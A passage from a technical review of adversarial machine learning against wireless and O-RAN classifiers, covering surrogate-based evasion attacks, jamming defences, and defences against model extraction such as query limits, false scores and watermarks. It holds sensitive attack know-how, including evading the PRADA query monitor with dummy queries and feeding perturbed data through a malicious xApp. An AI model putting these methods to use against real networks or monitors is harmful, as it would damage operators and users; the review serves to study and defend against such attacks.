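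That claim is too strong for attackers that overestimate the distance. Their attacks still worked at short range, though the excess power made them easier to detect. An attacker that did not need to avoid detection could transmit as if the receiver were far away, but it would then have little advantage over a plain jammer. Power was not the only difficulty. Even with distance left out of the model, the attacker that knew only averages did much worse than the one that knew the channel, because it could not correct the phase of each sample. All of these attackers had a perfect copy of the target.

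### Low-power perturbations from a surrogate

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, reach conclusions more favourable to the attacker. They simulated attacks on modulation classifiers and on protocol classifiers, which recognise whether a signal is Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G. The attacker started with the target's exact model and was given less knowledge at each step, until it did not even know the type of neural network and used a surrogate of the wrong type.

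One of the protocol classifiers was about 91 per cent accurate under ordinary noise. A perturbation with less than a tenth of the signal's power reduced its accuracy to 12.82 per cent when the attacker had the exact model, 19.69 per cent when the attacker knew the design but had to train a copy from a different random start, and 48.35 per cent when the attacker used a surrogate of the wrong type. Guessing among three protocols would give about 33 per cent, so the classifier still did better than chance against the least informed attacker.

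This differs from Kim and colleagues' finding that the surrogate's design hardly matters. But their two networks were of the same type and differed mainly in the number of hidden layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues paired a network that processes samples in sequence with one that detects local patterns. DeepFool, a more elaborate method that searches for the smallest change that flips the surrogate's answer, lost more strength than the simpler one-step method when the attacker's knowledge was incomplete. DeepFool relies on the surrogate to place the boundary accurately, and Kim's attacker had the same weakness when it used its surrogate to choose its power.

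Zhang and colleagues also tested a surrogate trained on the attacker's own received signals. The attack remained strong, but the simulated channels added noise without fading, so the attacker's data differed from the target's much less than in Kim's study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unmodified attacks might be less effective in a fading channel. Their simulation also treats noise on the path from attacker to target as part of the interference. At its highest level, this noise alone reduced accuracy to around 70 per cent, so the perturbation did not cause all of the accuracy loss in those runs.

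Timing was a more serious obstacle. The attacker computes each perturbation for a particular stretch of signal, and the two have to arrive together. Against the protocol classifier, a shift of a single sample weakened the attack considerably. At 20 million samples a second, a sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, in which a radio signal travels 15 metres. Against the modulation classifier, a shift of more than ten samples made weak perturbations no more effective than random noise of the same energy. Stronger perturbations lost less of their effect. Some delay is hard to avoid unless the signal is predictable, because the attacker has to receive the signal before computing a perturbation.

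A universal perturbation avoids part of this problem. It does not depend on the particular stretch of signal, so the attacker can compute it once in advance and use it on many inputs.

### Tests between real radios

Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, began with an attacker that knew the model. On a public set of modulated signals, they cut a modulation classifier's accuracy from 60 per cent to about a third of that without fading, and to about half of it in simulated fading when the attacker's signal was strong. They also used Wi-Fi and aircraft signals recorded from real devices, but still simulated the attacker's channel.

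In a longer paper with the same title, Restuccia and colleagues (2022) moved to real radios. Their testbed has 64 antennas on the ceiling of a roughly 200-square-metre office. Cables connect the antennas to the radios, but signals travel between antennas through the air. They trained a neural network to tell apart five radios of the same model by small hardware flaws, and it identified the right radio 59 per cent of the time.

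Five other radios then tried to pass as the first five, with no knowledge of the model and no surrogate. When they transmitted their own waveforms, the classifier mistook them for the intended radios 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance with five classes. Replaying genuine transmissions recorded by an eavesdropping radio raised the rate only to 30 per cent.

The classifier recognised the genuine radios only 59 per cent of the time, so even a perfect replay could hardly be expected to reach 100 per cent. The replay achieved about a quarter of the possible gain from 20 to 59 per cent. Restuccia and colleagues blame the channel, which is plausible because a replayed signal has travelled through the air twice. But the radios that record and replay the signal also add hardware flaws, which are what the classifier detects. Replaying a recording through the same radio that made the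 original transmission would help separate the two causes.

Their second attack, FIRNet, was far more successful. It passes the attacker's waveform through a filter that adds scaled and delayed copies of the signal, and adjusts the filter until the target produces the desired classification. With tight limits on the filter, the target assigned every waveform to the same radio and the attack failed. Looser limits raised the fooling rate to 79 per cent, and a filter with 20 coefficients raised it to 97 per cent. The classifier mistook the imitations for the intended radios more often than it correctly identified the genuine ones, probably because the attacker optimised its signal for the classifier instead of copying a device.

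For this, however, the attacker had to see the target's score for every radio after each transmission. A receiver would not normally send these scores to an outsider. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that the attacker could use ACKs instead, but did not test this on the radios. An ACK also carries much less information than five scores. They do not report how many transmissions the training took. FIRNet learns directly from the target rather than from a surrogate, so the result shows that a shaped signal can survive a real indoor channel, but not that an attacker can design one using a copy of the target.

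### Applications inside open radio access networks

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator, mainly base stations and the systems that control them. Traditionally, one vendor supplied most of it as a closed product. The open version, O-RAN, divides the network into parts from different vendors and lets third-party applications make some control decisions. According to *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), one controller handles decisions that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second and hosts applications called xApps. A second handles slower decisions and hosts applications called rApps.

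These applications share data about the network, so a malicious one may be able to copy another without receiving any radio signal. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, tested such an attack:

1. The attacker records the data that the target application reads and the label it returns.
2. It trains several kinds of neural network on these pairs and keeps the one that agrees best with the target on examples held back from training.
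3. It uses this surrogate to compute a perturbation.
4. It writes the altered data to the shared database, where the target reads them.

The first target was an xApp that detects interference from jammers. The table shows its accuracy under attacks built on surrogates of different designs ("Base" and "1L" are the paper's labels). ε is the largest change allowed to any input value. Tailored perturbations, unlike universal ones, are each made for a single input.

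| Surrogate | Tailored, ε = 0.1 | Tailored, ε = 0.2 | Tailored, ε = 0.5 | Universal, ε = 0.2 | Universal, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| ResNet | 70.7% | 50.3% | 25.8% | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet | 87.2% | 66.2% | 22.1% | 89.2% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 89.9% | 63.6% | 38.2% | 92.7% | 59.8% |
| 1L | 97.2% | 81.0% | 47.2% | 97.4% | 72.0% |

Gajjar and colleagues describe their attack as on par with earlier white-box attacks, but its strength varied widely with the surrogate. At ε = 0.1, tailored perturbations reduced the target's accuracy to 22.0 per cent with one surrogate but left it at 97.2 per cent with another. They consider tailored perturbations too slow for xApps, which leaves universal ones, and at ε = 0.2 the universal perturbations from four of the five surrogates barely affected the target.

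Comparing universal and tailored perturbations at the same ε is somewhat unfair to the universal ones, which changed the inputs less on average. With DenseNet, a universal perturbation with an average size of 0.159 reduced accuracy to 37.3 per cent, while tailored ones averaging 0.194 reduced it only to 66.2 per cent. With Base and ResNet, tailored perturbations remained stronger at similar sizes.

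The second target was an rApp that switches cells off to save power. The attacker used a universal perturbation aimed at a particular wrong decision, because shutting down all the extra cells at a busy hour does more harm than shutting down a few. Gajjar and colleagues ran this test on an emulator and report that the attack was effective against both applications.

In the test, the interference xApp ran on a network that transmitted over the air, but the attack went through the database. The attacker reads the same input as the target and changes it directly, so h_ba and h_at in the earlier equations don't matter. This makes the test more like an attack on an image classifier than an attack by a distant radio.

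The attack then depends on whether the attacker can read and write the shared data. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) makes the same assumption for an attack on traffic steering, and argues that deploying a malicious xApp costs less than jamming or setting up fake network equipment. It cites an O-RAN working group's finding that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. According to Gajjar, the security requirements now oblige the controller to authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the shared data, and to restrict what each application may do. An attacker would therefore need a malicious application to pass the operator's checks and then receive overly broad permissions. Gajjar and colleagues consider this realistic because operators may misconfigure permissions and most controllers do not monitor an application's behaviour after installation.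 They cite breaches at telecom companies as support, but none of these involved a copied O-RAN model.

An outsider might succeed with less access. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an authorised customer of the network's analytics feed passed the data to a jammer. With simple thresholds or clustering, the jammer did about as much damage as constant jamming while using much less energy. The attack needs no write access and apparently no copy of a classifier.

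### Which parts of the attack have run on real radios

The words "over the air" in a title often describe the attacker's position rather than the test. Sagduyu, Shi and their colleagues used the phrase in the titles of their spectrum-poisoning and membership-inference studies, but they simulated the radio channels. The table lists what each attacker knew separately from how the researchers tested the attack.

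| Study | Attacker's knowledge of the target | Surrogate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and colleagues | Full model | No | Simulated |
| Kim and colleagues | Its decisions and, in most tests, its exact input | Yes | Simulated |
| Sinha and Soysal | Full model and training data | No | Simulated |
| Zhang and colleagues | From the full model to nothing about its design | Yes | Simulated |
| Restuccia and colleagues, replay | None | No | Over the air |
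| Restuccia and colleagues, FIRNet | Its scores | No | Over the air |
| Gajjar and colleagues, interference | Its inputs and labels | Yes | Live network, altered through a database |
| Gajjar and colleagues, power saving | Its inputs and labels | Yes | Emulated |

None of these attackers observed a target by radio, trained a surrogate on those observations and then used the surrogate to attack the same target by radio. The hardware tests covered separate parts of this process. Restuccia's eavesdropper recorded real signals but learned nothing from them, and FIRNet delivered a shaped signal but needed the target's scores. Gajjar's attacker built and used a surrogate, but not over the air. Success in these separate tests does not show that the full attack would work, because in Kim's and Sinha's simulations the main difficulties arose in the steps that the hardware tests left out or made easier.

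Gajjar and colleagues also cite RAFA, an attack in which transmitted waveforms misled wireless classifiers without inside access. They describe it only briefly and don't say whether the attacker trained a surrogate. Restuccia's testbed had most of what a complete test would need, including an eavesdropping radio, attacking radios and a working classifier. The remaining steps were to train a surrogate on the eavesdropper's recordings, labelled using only the receiver's visible behaviour, and to compare its attacks with replayed signals and with noise of equal power.

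## Trials of defences

Erpek and colleagues used the same simulation as for their jammer to test a defence that makes what the jammer overhears less reliable, since a radio cannot stop it from listening. In some slots, the transmitter deliberately stays silent on an idle channel or transmits on a busy one. The jammer trains its surrogate on the resulting ACKs and learns a distorted version of the radio's behaviour, so the defence is in effect a causative attack on the jammer.

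### Deliberate mistakes by the transmitter

The transmitter's classifier gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 and treats the channel as idle if the score is below 0.25. A score close to 0 or 1 means the classifier is confident, and the jammer can most easily predict the radio's behaviour in those slots. The transmitter therefore deliberately makes its mistakes there, so that a few of them distort the surrogate as much as possible. The table shows throughput, in packets per slot, under each type of jammer.

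| Wrong decisions | Learned jammer | Threshold jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.383 |
| 10% | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.268 |
| 40% | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 0.170 | 0.084 | 0.192 |

A rate of 20 per cent worked best against the learned jammer, raising throughput from 0.050 to 0.216 packets per slot. The jammer had reduced throughput by 0.716, so the defence restored about 23 per cent of the loss. Above 20 per cent, the radio lost more packets through its own mistakes than it saved.

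The deliberate mistakes also reduce throughput when nobody is jamming. With mistakes at 20 per cent, the jammer's error rates are consistent with 311 packets arriving without jamming, almost a fifth fewer than the 383 for a radio that made no deliberate mistakes.

These error rates also help explain why the defence worked. Erpek and colleagues tuned the jammer to keep the larger of its two error rates as low as possible, so once an idle channel no longer guaranteed a packet, it skipped slots to avoid false alarms. It missed 102 of the 311 packets and transmitted in about 272 slots, down from 384 without the defence. They did not test a jammer tuned to favour damage over saving power, which could transmit whenever it judged the channel idle. That would take about 400 transmissions in 500 slots, only slightly more than the jammer made against the undefended radio, and would stop nearly every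 packet.

### Searching for the right number of mistakes

The defence backfires against jammers that do not learn. Misleading examples have no effect on a fixed threshold or a random choice, so the radio only loses the packets it holds back. Because the transmitter may not know which type of jammer it faces, Erpek and colleagues let it search for the best rate:

1. The transmitter tries a series of rates, such as 0, 10 and 20 per cent, for 500 slots each, and counts the ACKs it receives.
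2. It picks the rate with the highest throughput.
3. It tries rates slightly above and below that one, and repeats this with smaller steps until throughput stops improving.

The search settled on 20 per cent against the learned jammer, because throughput was lower at 15 per cent (0.182) and 25 per cent (0.202). It settled on zero against the other two jammers. The search took about ten rounds, or 5,000 slots, which is more than 80 minutes at the one reading per second that Erpek and colleagues assume for the jammer's data collection.

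A jammer can exploit this delay by switching methods. If the radio has settled on 20 per cent and the jammer changes to the threshold rule, throughput drops to 0.120, below the 0.140 the radio would get without the defence. Erpek and colleagues accept that the radio can keep up only if the search finishes before the jammer switches again. If the jammer can choose freely between the two methods, the safest of the tested rates is 10 per cent, because neither method then reduces throughput below 0.124, but this rate recovers only about a tenth of the throughput originally lost.

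The search also turns the defence off while the jammer is collecting its training data, because the jammer listens silently before it attacks, and during that time the radio's throughput is highest with no deliberate mistakes. The results in the table assume that the jammer trains a new surrogate at each level of defence. A jammer that had trained earlier, when the radio was making no deliberate mistakes, could keep using that surrogate, so the radio would have to make deliberate mistakes all the time and lose almost a fifth of its packets.

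### Protecting the sensing period

Sagduyu and colleagues applied the same defence to spectrum poisoning, in which the attacker makes an idle channel look busy. They also chose at random among the slots classified with the most confidence, so that the attacker could not learn a fixed pattern of mistakes.

| Wrong decisions | Normalised throughput | Transmissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.13% | 75.00% |
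| 10% | 15.63% | 15.31% |
| 20% | 41.67% | 28.78% |
| 40% | 51.04% | 18.22% |
| 60% | 76.04% | 18.07% |
| 80% | 56.25% | 13.30% |

At 60 per cent, the radio recovered much of its throughput by transmitting in most slots, whether busy or idle. The throughput and success rate imply that it got 73 packets through in about 404 transmissions. Only 96 of the 500 slots were idle, so it must have transmitted in at least 308 busy slots, over the traffic it was supposed to avoid.

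A radio that ignored its sensor and transmitted in every slot would have had even higher throughput. The attack corrupts only the sensing period, so about 95 packets would have arrived, for a normalised throughput of 99 per cent and a success rate of 19 per cent. At high rates, the defence therefore comes close to giving up sensing, which a cognitive radio that shares a channel with licence holders cannot do.

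### Protecting allocations and training data

Shi and colleagues tried several defences for the base station that learns to allocate resource blocks:

- **Q-Protect** stops updating the base station's table of estimates once the average reward has dropped by 10 per cent, so that jamming cannot corrupt the table further.
- **RandomOpt** picks at random among allocations with equally good estimates.
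- **RandomTop** picks at random among all allocations whose estimate is at least half the best one, which can cost some reward even without an attack.
- **MisNACK** has user devices report failed transmissions on a block that is free of jamming. If all of a device's blocks are jammed, the device sends several reports, so that the attacker overestimates its success.

Shi and colleagues combined Q-Protect, RandomTop and MisNACK in the network with five blocks. When the attacker jammed two blocks, the total loss of reward fell from 418 to 321. Random jamming had caused a loss of 308 without any defence, so the combination removed most of the attacker's gain from learning. When the attacker jammed one block, however, the loss rose slightly, from 253 to 267.

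Shi and colleagues claim that the attacker cannot circumvent these defences. This is doubtful for MisNACK, which assumes that the attacker listens only to the blocks it is jamming. An attacker that listened to every block would hear the reports. Q-Protect also has a drawback. The base station found a way around the myopic attacker's jamming, but it cannot do this once it has stopped learning.

To defend against membership inference, Shi and Sagduyu changed the scores that the eavesdropper overhears. The service provider trains its own version of the attack and adjusts each set of scores until this version can hardly tell members from non-members, without changing which class scores highest. The accuracy of the real attack fell from 97.88 to 50 per cent because the attacker now called every signal a member. But they did not retrain the attacker on adjusted scores, as an attacker who knew of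 the defence could do. Even the provider's own version, which the adjustments were designed to defeat, had an accuracy of 62 per cent.

The defence reduced the attacker's accuracy by only about 5 per cent in the harder setting, where the attacker has to separate old and new signals from the same device. It may also inconvenience honest users, because a device that the provider wrongly rejects is supposed to use its scores to work out how to improve its signal.

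### Decoys and hidden transmissions

Later work has studied ways to deceive or hide from reactive jammers, which respond to the signals they detect. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* cites several such papers from 2022 to 2024.

Costa and Sagduyu (2024), in *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming*, analysed a helper that sends meaningless decoy messages while the real transmitter is silent. The jammer detects signals with a neural network and has a fixed average power, so the more often it jams, the less power it can use each time. Costa and Sagduyu measure success by the peak age of information, which is how old the receiver's latest update has become just before the next one arrives. If the transmitter sends each update as soon as it generates it, the average peak age is

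A = 1 / (λ(1 − p)) + D

where λ is the number of updates per slot, p is the share lost, and D is the time needed to send one. With 0.6 updates per slot, a loss of 50 per cent and a sending time of one slot, A is about 4.3 slots. Reducing the loss to 45 per cent lowers it to about 4.0.

The reported gains were modest. When real messages filled 60 per cent of the slots, decoys reduced the jammer's power by about 4 per cent and the peak age by just over 8 per cent. When real messages filled only 20 per cent, the peak age fell by more than 11 per cent. Costa and Sagduyu assume that the decoy's signal reaches the jammer about twice as strong as the real one. This makes the decoys more effective, but it might also help the jammer tell them from real messages. They acknowledge that against a jammer trained to recognise decoys, the helper might have to vary its transmissions or imitate the real transmitter.

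*Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (Hazra and Harshan, 2026) considers a jammer that blocks one user's frequency and watches the other frequencies for signs that the user has moved. The user moves to a nearby helper's frequency, and the two coordinate their power so that the energy on each frequency looks almost unchanged. In one tested setting, the helper transmits with 99 per cent of its usual energy and the user supplies the other 1 per cent.

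Hazra and Harshan recorded signals from real radios placed less than a metre apart indoors, and trained four kinds of classifier to detect the change. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the classifiers were 57.5 to 59.9 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training them on labelled recordings of the countermeasure, to represent an adversary that had already seen it, helped little. These recordings are better evidence than a simulation.

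Still, an accuracy of 59.9 per cent means that the best classifier flagged about 40 per cent of the altered samples and 20 per cent of the ordinary ones. If each sample is the energy of a single symbol, as the description suggests, the jammer could combine many samples. It would flag about 400 of 1,000 altered samples, compared with about 200 of 1,000 ordinary ones, and that difference would be easy to detect. The recordings also covered only the helper's frequency, and the test did not include the base station that has to decode both signals.

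### Giving queried attackers less information

The operator of a classifier can limit what each answer reveals by returning only the label, rounding the scores, or returning only the few highest scores. This disadvantages honest users who need the scores, for example to pass uncertain cases to a person. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) notes that restricting answers in this way generally makes a model less useful.

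*ES Attack* (2020) measured the effect on a data-free attack, which queries the target with synthetic images. The table gives the copy's accuracy on four sets of images.

| Data set | Full scores | Rounded scores | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| MNIST | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| KMNIST | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

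Rounding had almost no effect on three of the data sets, and returning only the highest scores made a large difference only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the copy became more accurate under both restrictions. Repeated runs probably vary by several points, so the smaller differences mean little. Rounding is more effective against attacks that recover a neural network's exact weights.

Returning only labels slows copying but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without scores. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes its own defence, reports that DFMS, a data-free attack, produces accurate copies from labels alone.

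### Returning false scores

The operator can also falsify the scores without changing which class scores highest. This doesn't affect users who need only the label, but an attacker who trains on the scores learns from false data.

*QUEEN* (2024) uses false scores to push the surrogate in the wrong direction. If the target's actual score is y and the surrogate's current score is p, training on y moves the surrogate from p towards y. Training on 2p − y moves it away from y. For example, if the target's actual score for one of two classes is 0.8 and the surrogate's is 0.7, the target returns 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. This is still the higher of the two returned scores, but training on it lowers the surrogate's score instead of raising it. However, the operator has to estimate p because it does not have the attacker's surrogate.

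*Model-Guardian* (2025) limits the harm to honest users by adapting its answers to each user's past queries. It learns to recognise copying by training on real images and on synthetic ones made by a data-free attack, a GAN and another type of image generator. It then returns deceptive predictions, while limiting how much accuracy the model may lose. An attacker who queries with real photographs, as Knockoff Nets does, may look less suspicious than one who uses generated images.

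An attacker who knows about false scores can ignore them and train on the labels. A defence that keeps every label correct can therefore, at most, limit the attacker to the labels. *QUEEN* proves a limit on how closely any attacker can reconstruct the original scores from the false ones, but an attacker who trains on labels does not need the original scores.

To go further, the operator has to return some wrong labels, which harms honest users too. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any such defence as a procedure that returns a wrong answer with a certain probability, and proves that it increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor. The increase is small because the attacker can repeat each query and take the most common answer. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong at random, a 99 per cent chance of getting every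 majority right requires 19 repetitions per query for 1,000 different queries and 31 for a million. Repetition doesn't help if the operator always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, but the attacker may be able to query slightly different inputs instead.

Some defences change the model instead of its answers. In 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* presented an attack on one such defence, which trains a network so that its weights are harder to recover.

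### Limiting and monitoring queries

A limit on the number of calls slows down any attack that needs many answers, but it also restricts honest users with a lot of data. The limit applies to each account, so an attacker can get around it by using more accounts. At 1,000 calls a day per account, a data-free attack with 2 million queries would take more than five years with one account, but two days with 1,000. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) uses a proof-of-work scheme, in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. Extra accounts do not reduce the total computation, but honest users also have to wait for their computation and pay for it.

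Some defences monitor accounts for queries that seem unusual. *PRADA* (2018) measures how far each new query is from the user's earlier ones. It assumes that honest users' distances follow a normal distribution, and it flags an account whose distances deviate too much from one. The operator has to store and compare past queries, and an honest user with unusual data may trigger a false alarm.

*PRADA* also describes how an attacker can evade it, by carefully choosing the step size between queries or by adding dummy queries that make the distances look normal. In a test on traffic signs, an attack with 6,680 useful queries needed 41,160 dummy ones to avoid detection, or about seven times as many queries in total. With a limit of 1,000 calls a day, this would have lengthened the attack from 7 days to 48 on a single account.

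Newer attacks may not need dummy queries. *ES Attack* ran PRADA on 300,000 of its synthetic images for MNIST, and PRADA flagged none, possibly because the attack generates its images from normally distributed noise. *ES Attack* also judged PRADA too slow for a commercial service. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* lists several later detectors, including SEAT, which looks for similarities between queries, and HODA, which is based on how hard queries are to classify.

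A monitor that uses only the queries cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest user if the attacker draws queries from the same distribution as honest users' inputs and sends the same number. It will flag both at the same rate, so it cannot catch more of these attackers without also blocking more honest users. The attacker can no longer choose the most informative queries, but this makes little difference when the target is a logistic model that returns exact probabilities.

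*QUEEN* offers a more positive guarantee by limiting how many sensitive queries the target answers with its true output and using learning theory to relate that number to the copy's error. To benefit in practice, an operator has to recognise the sensitive queries and count them correctly even if the attacker spreads them over many accounts. Learning theory results also usually describe the worst case for a whole family of models, so an attacker who starts from a similar pretrained network may need fewer answers.

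### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark helps an owner prove that a model has been copied. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, called triggers, and later tries these inputs on a suspected copy. A fingerprint serves the same purpose but relies on peculiarities the model already has, so the owner does not have to change its training. Fingerprints therefore do not affect the answers honest users get, while a watermark makes the model give deliberately wrong answers to rare inputs.

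Suppose the owner has ten triggers, and an unrelated model would give the expected answer to each about one time in ten. If a suspected copy gives the expected answer to six, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 7,000, so the evidence can survive even if copying loses some of the triggers. An attacker who knows about the watermark may try to remove it by further training. The copy may also never have acquired the watermark, since ordinary queries are unlikely to include the triggers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* lists work on "entangled" watermarks, which are intended specifically to protect against model extraction.

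*Proof-of-Learning* proposes using the training process as evidence of who owns a model. The real owner can show how it trained the model, which someone who only copied its answers cannot easily do.

All these methods require access to the suspected copy. They suit a company that finds a competitor selling a model like its own, but not the owner of a spam filter, because a spammer has no reason to let anyone else query the surrogate.

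### What a radio can use

Rate limits, proof of work and query monitoring do not work against a jammer that only listens. Watermarks do not help either, because the jammer keeps its surrogate private. Hiding or falsifying scores is useful only in the unusual case where a radio system transmits them, as in the membership-inference study. Limits and monitoring can work against a malicious application inside an open radio access network, because the operator can restrict and record its access to the shared database.

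Sagduyu and colleagues explain why adding random noise to a neural network's weights, another common defence, also fails against a jammer. The noise can confuse an attacker who reads the network's outputs, but a jammer sees only whether transmissions succeed. A little noise rarely changes the radio's decisions, so the jammer notices no difference, while enough noise to change them makes the radio perform worse.

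A radio has to change or hide its observable behaviour. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest falsifying the ACKs instead of the transmissions, so that fewer packets are lost. The transmitter adds a one-bit flag to tell the receiver when to mislead the attacker. On an idle channel, the packet arrives but the receiver sends no ACK. On a busy channel, the transmitter sends only the flag, and the receiver answers with an ACK as if a packet had arrived.

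Sagduyu and colleagues expect this to mislead the attacker as much as wrong transmissions do while letting more packets through, but they report no results for it. The transmitter would also lose its usual confirmation that a packet had arrived. An attacker that measured power during the data period could detect packets that were not followed by an ACK, and label its training examples by those transmissions instead of by ACKs.
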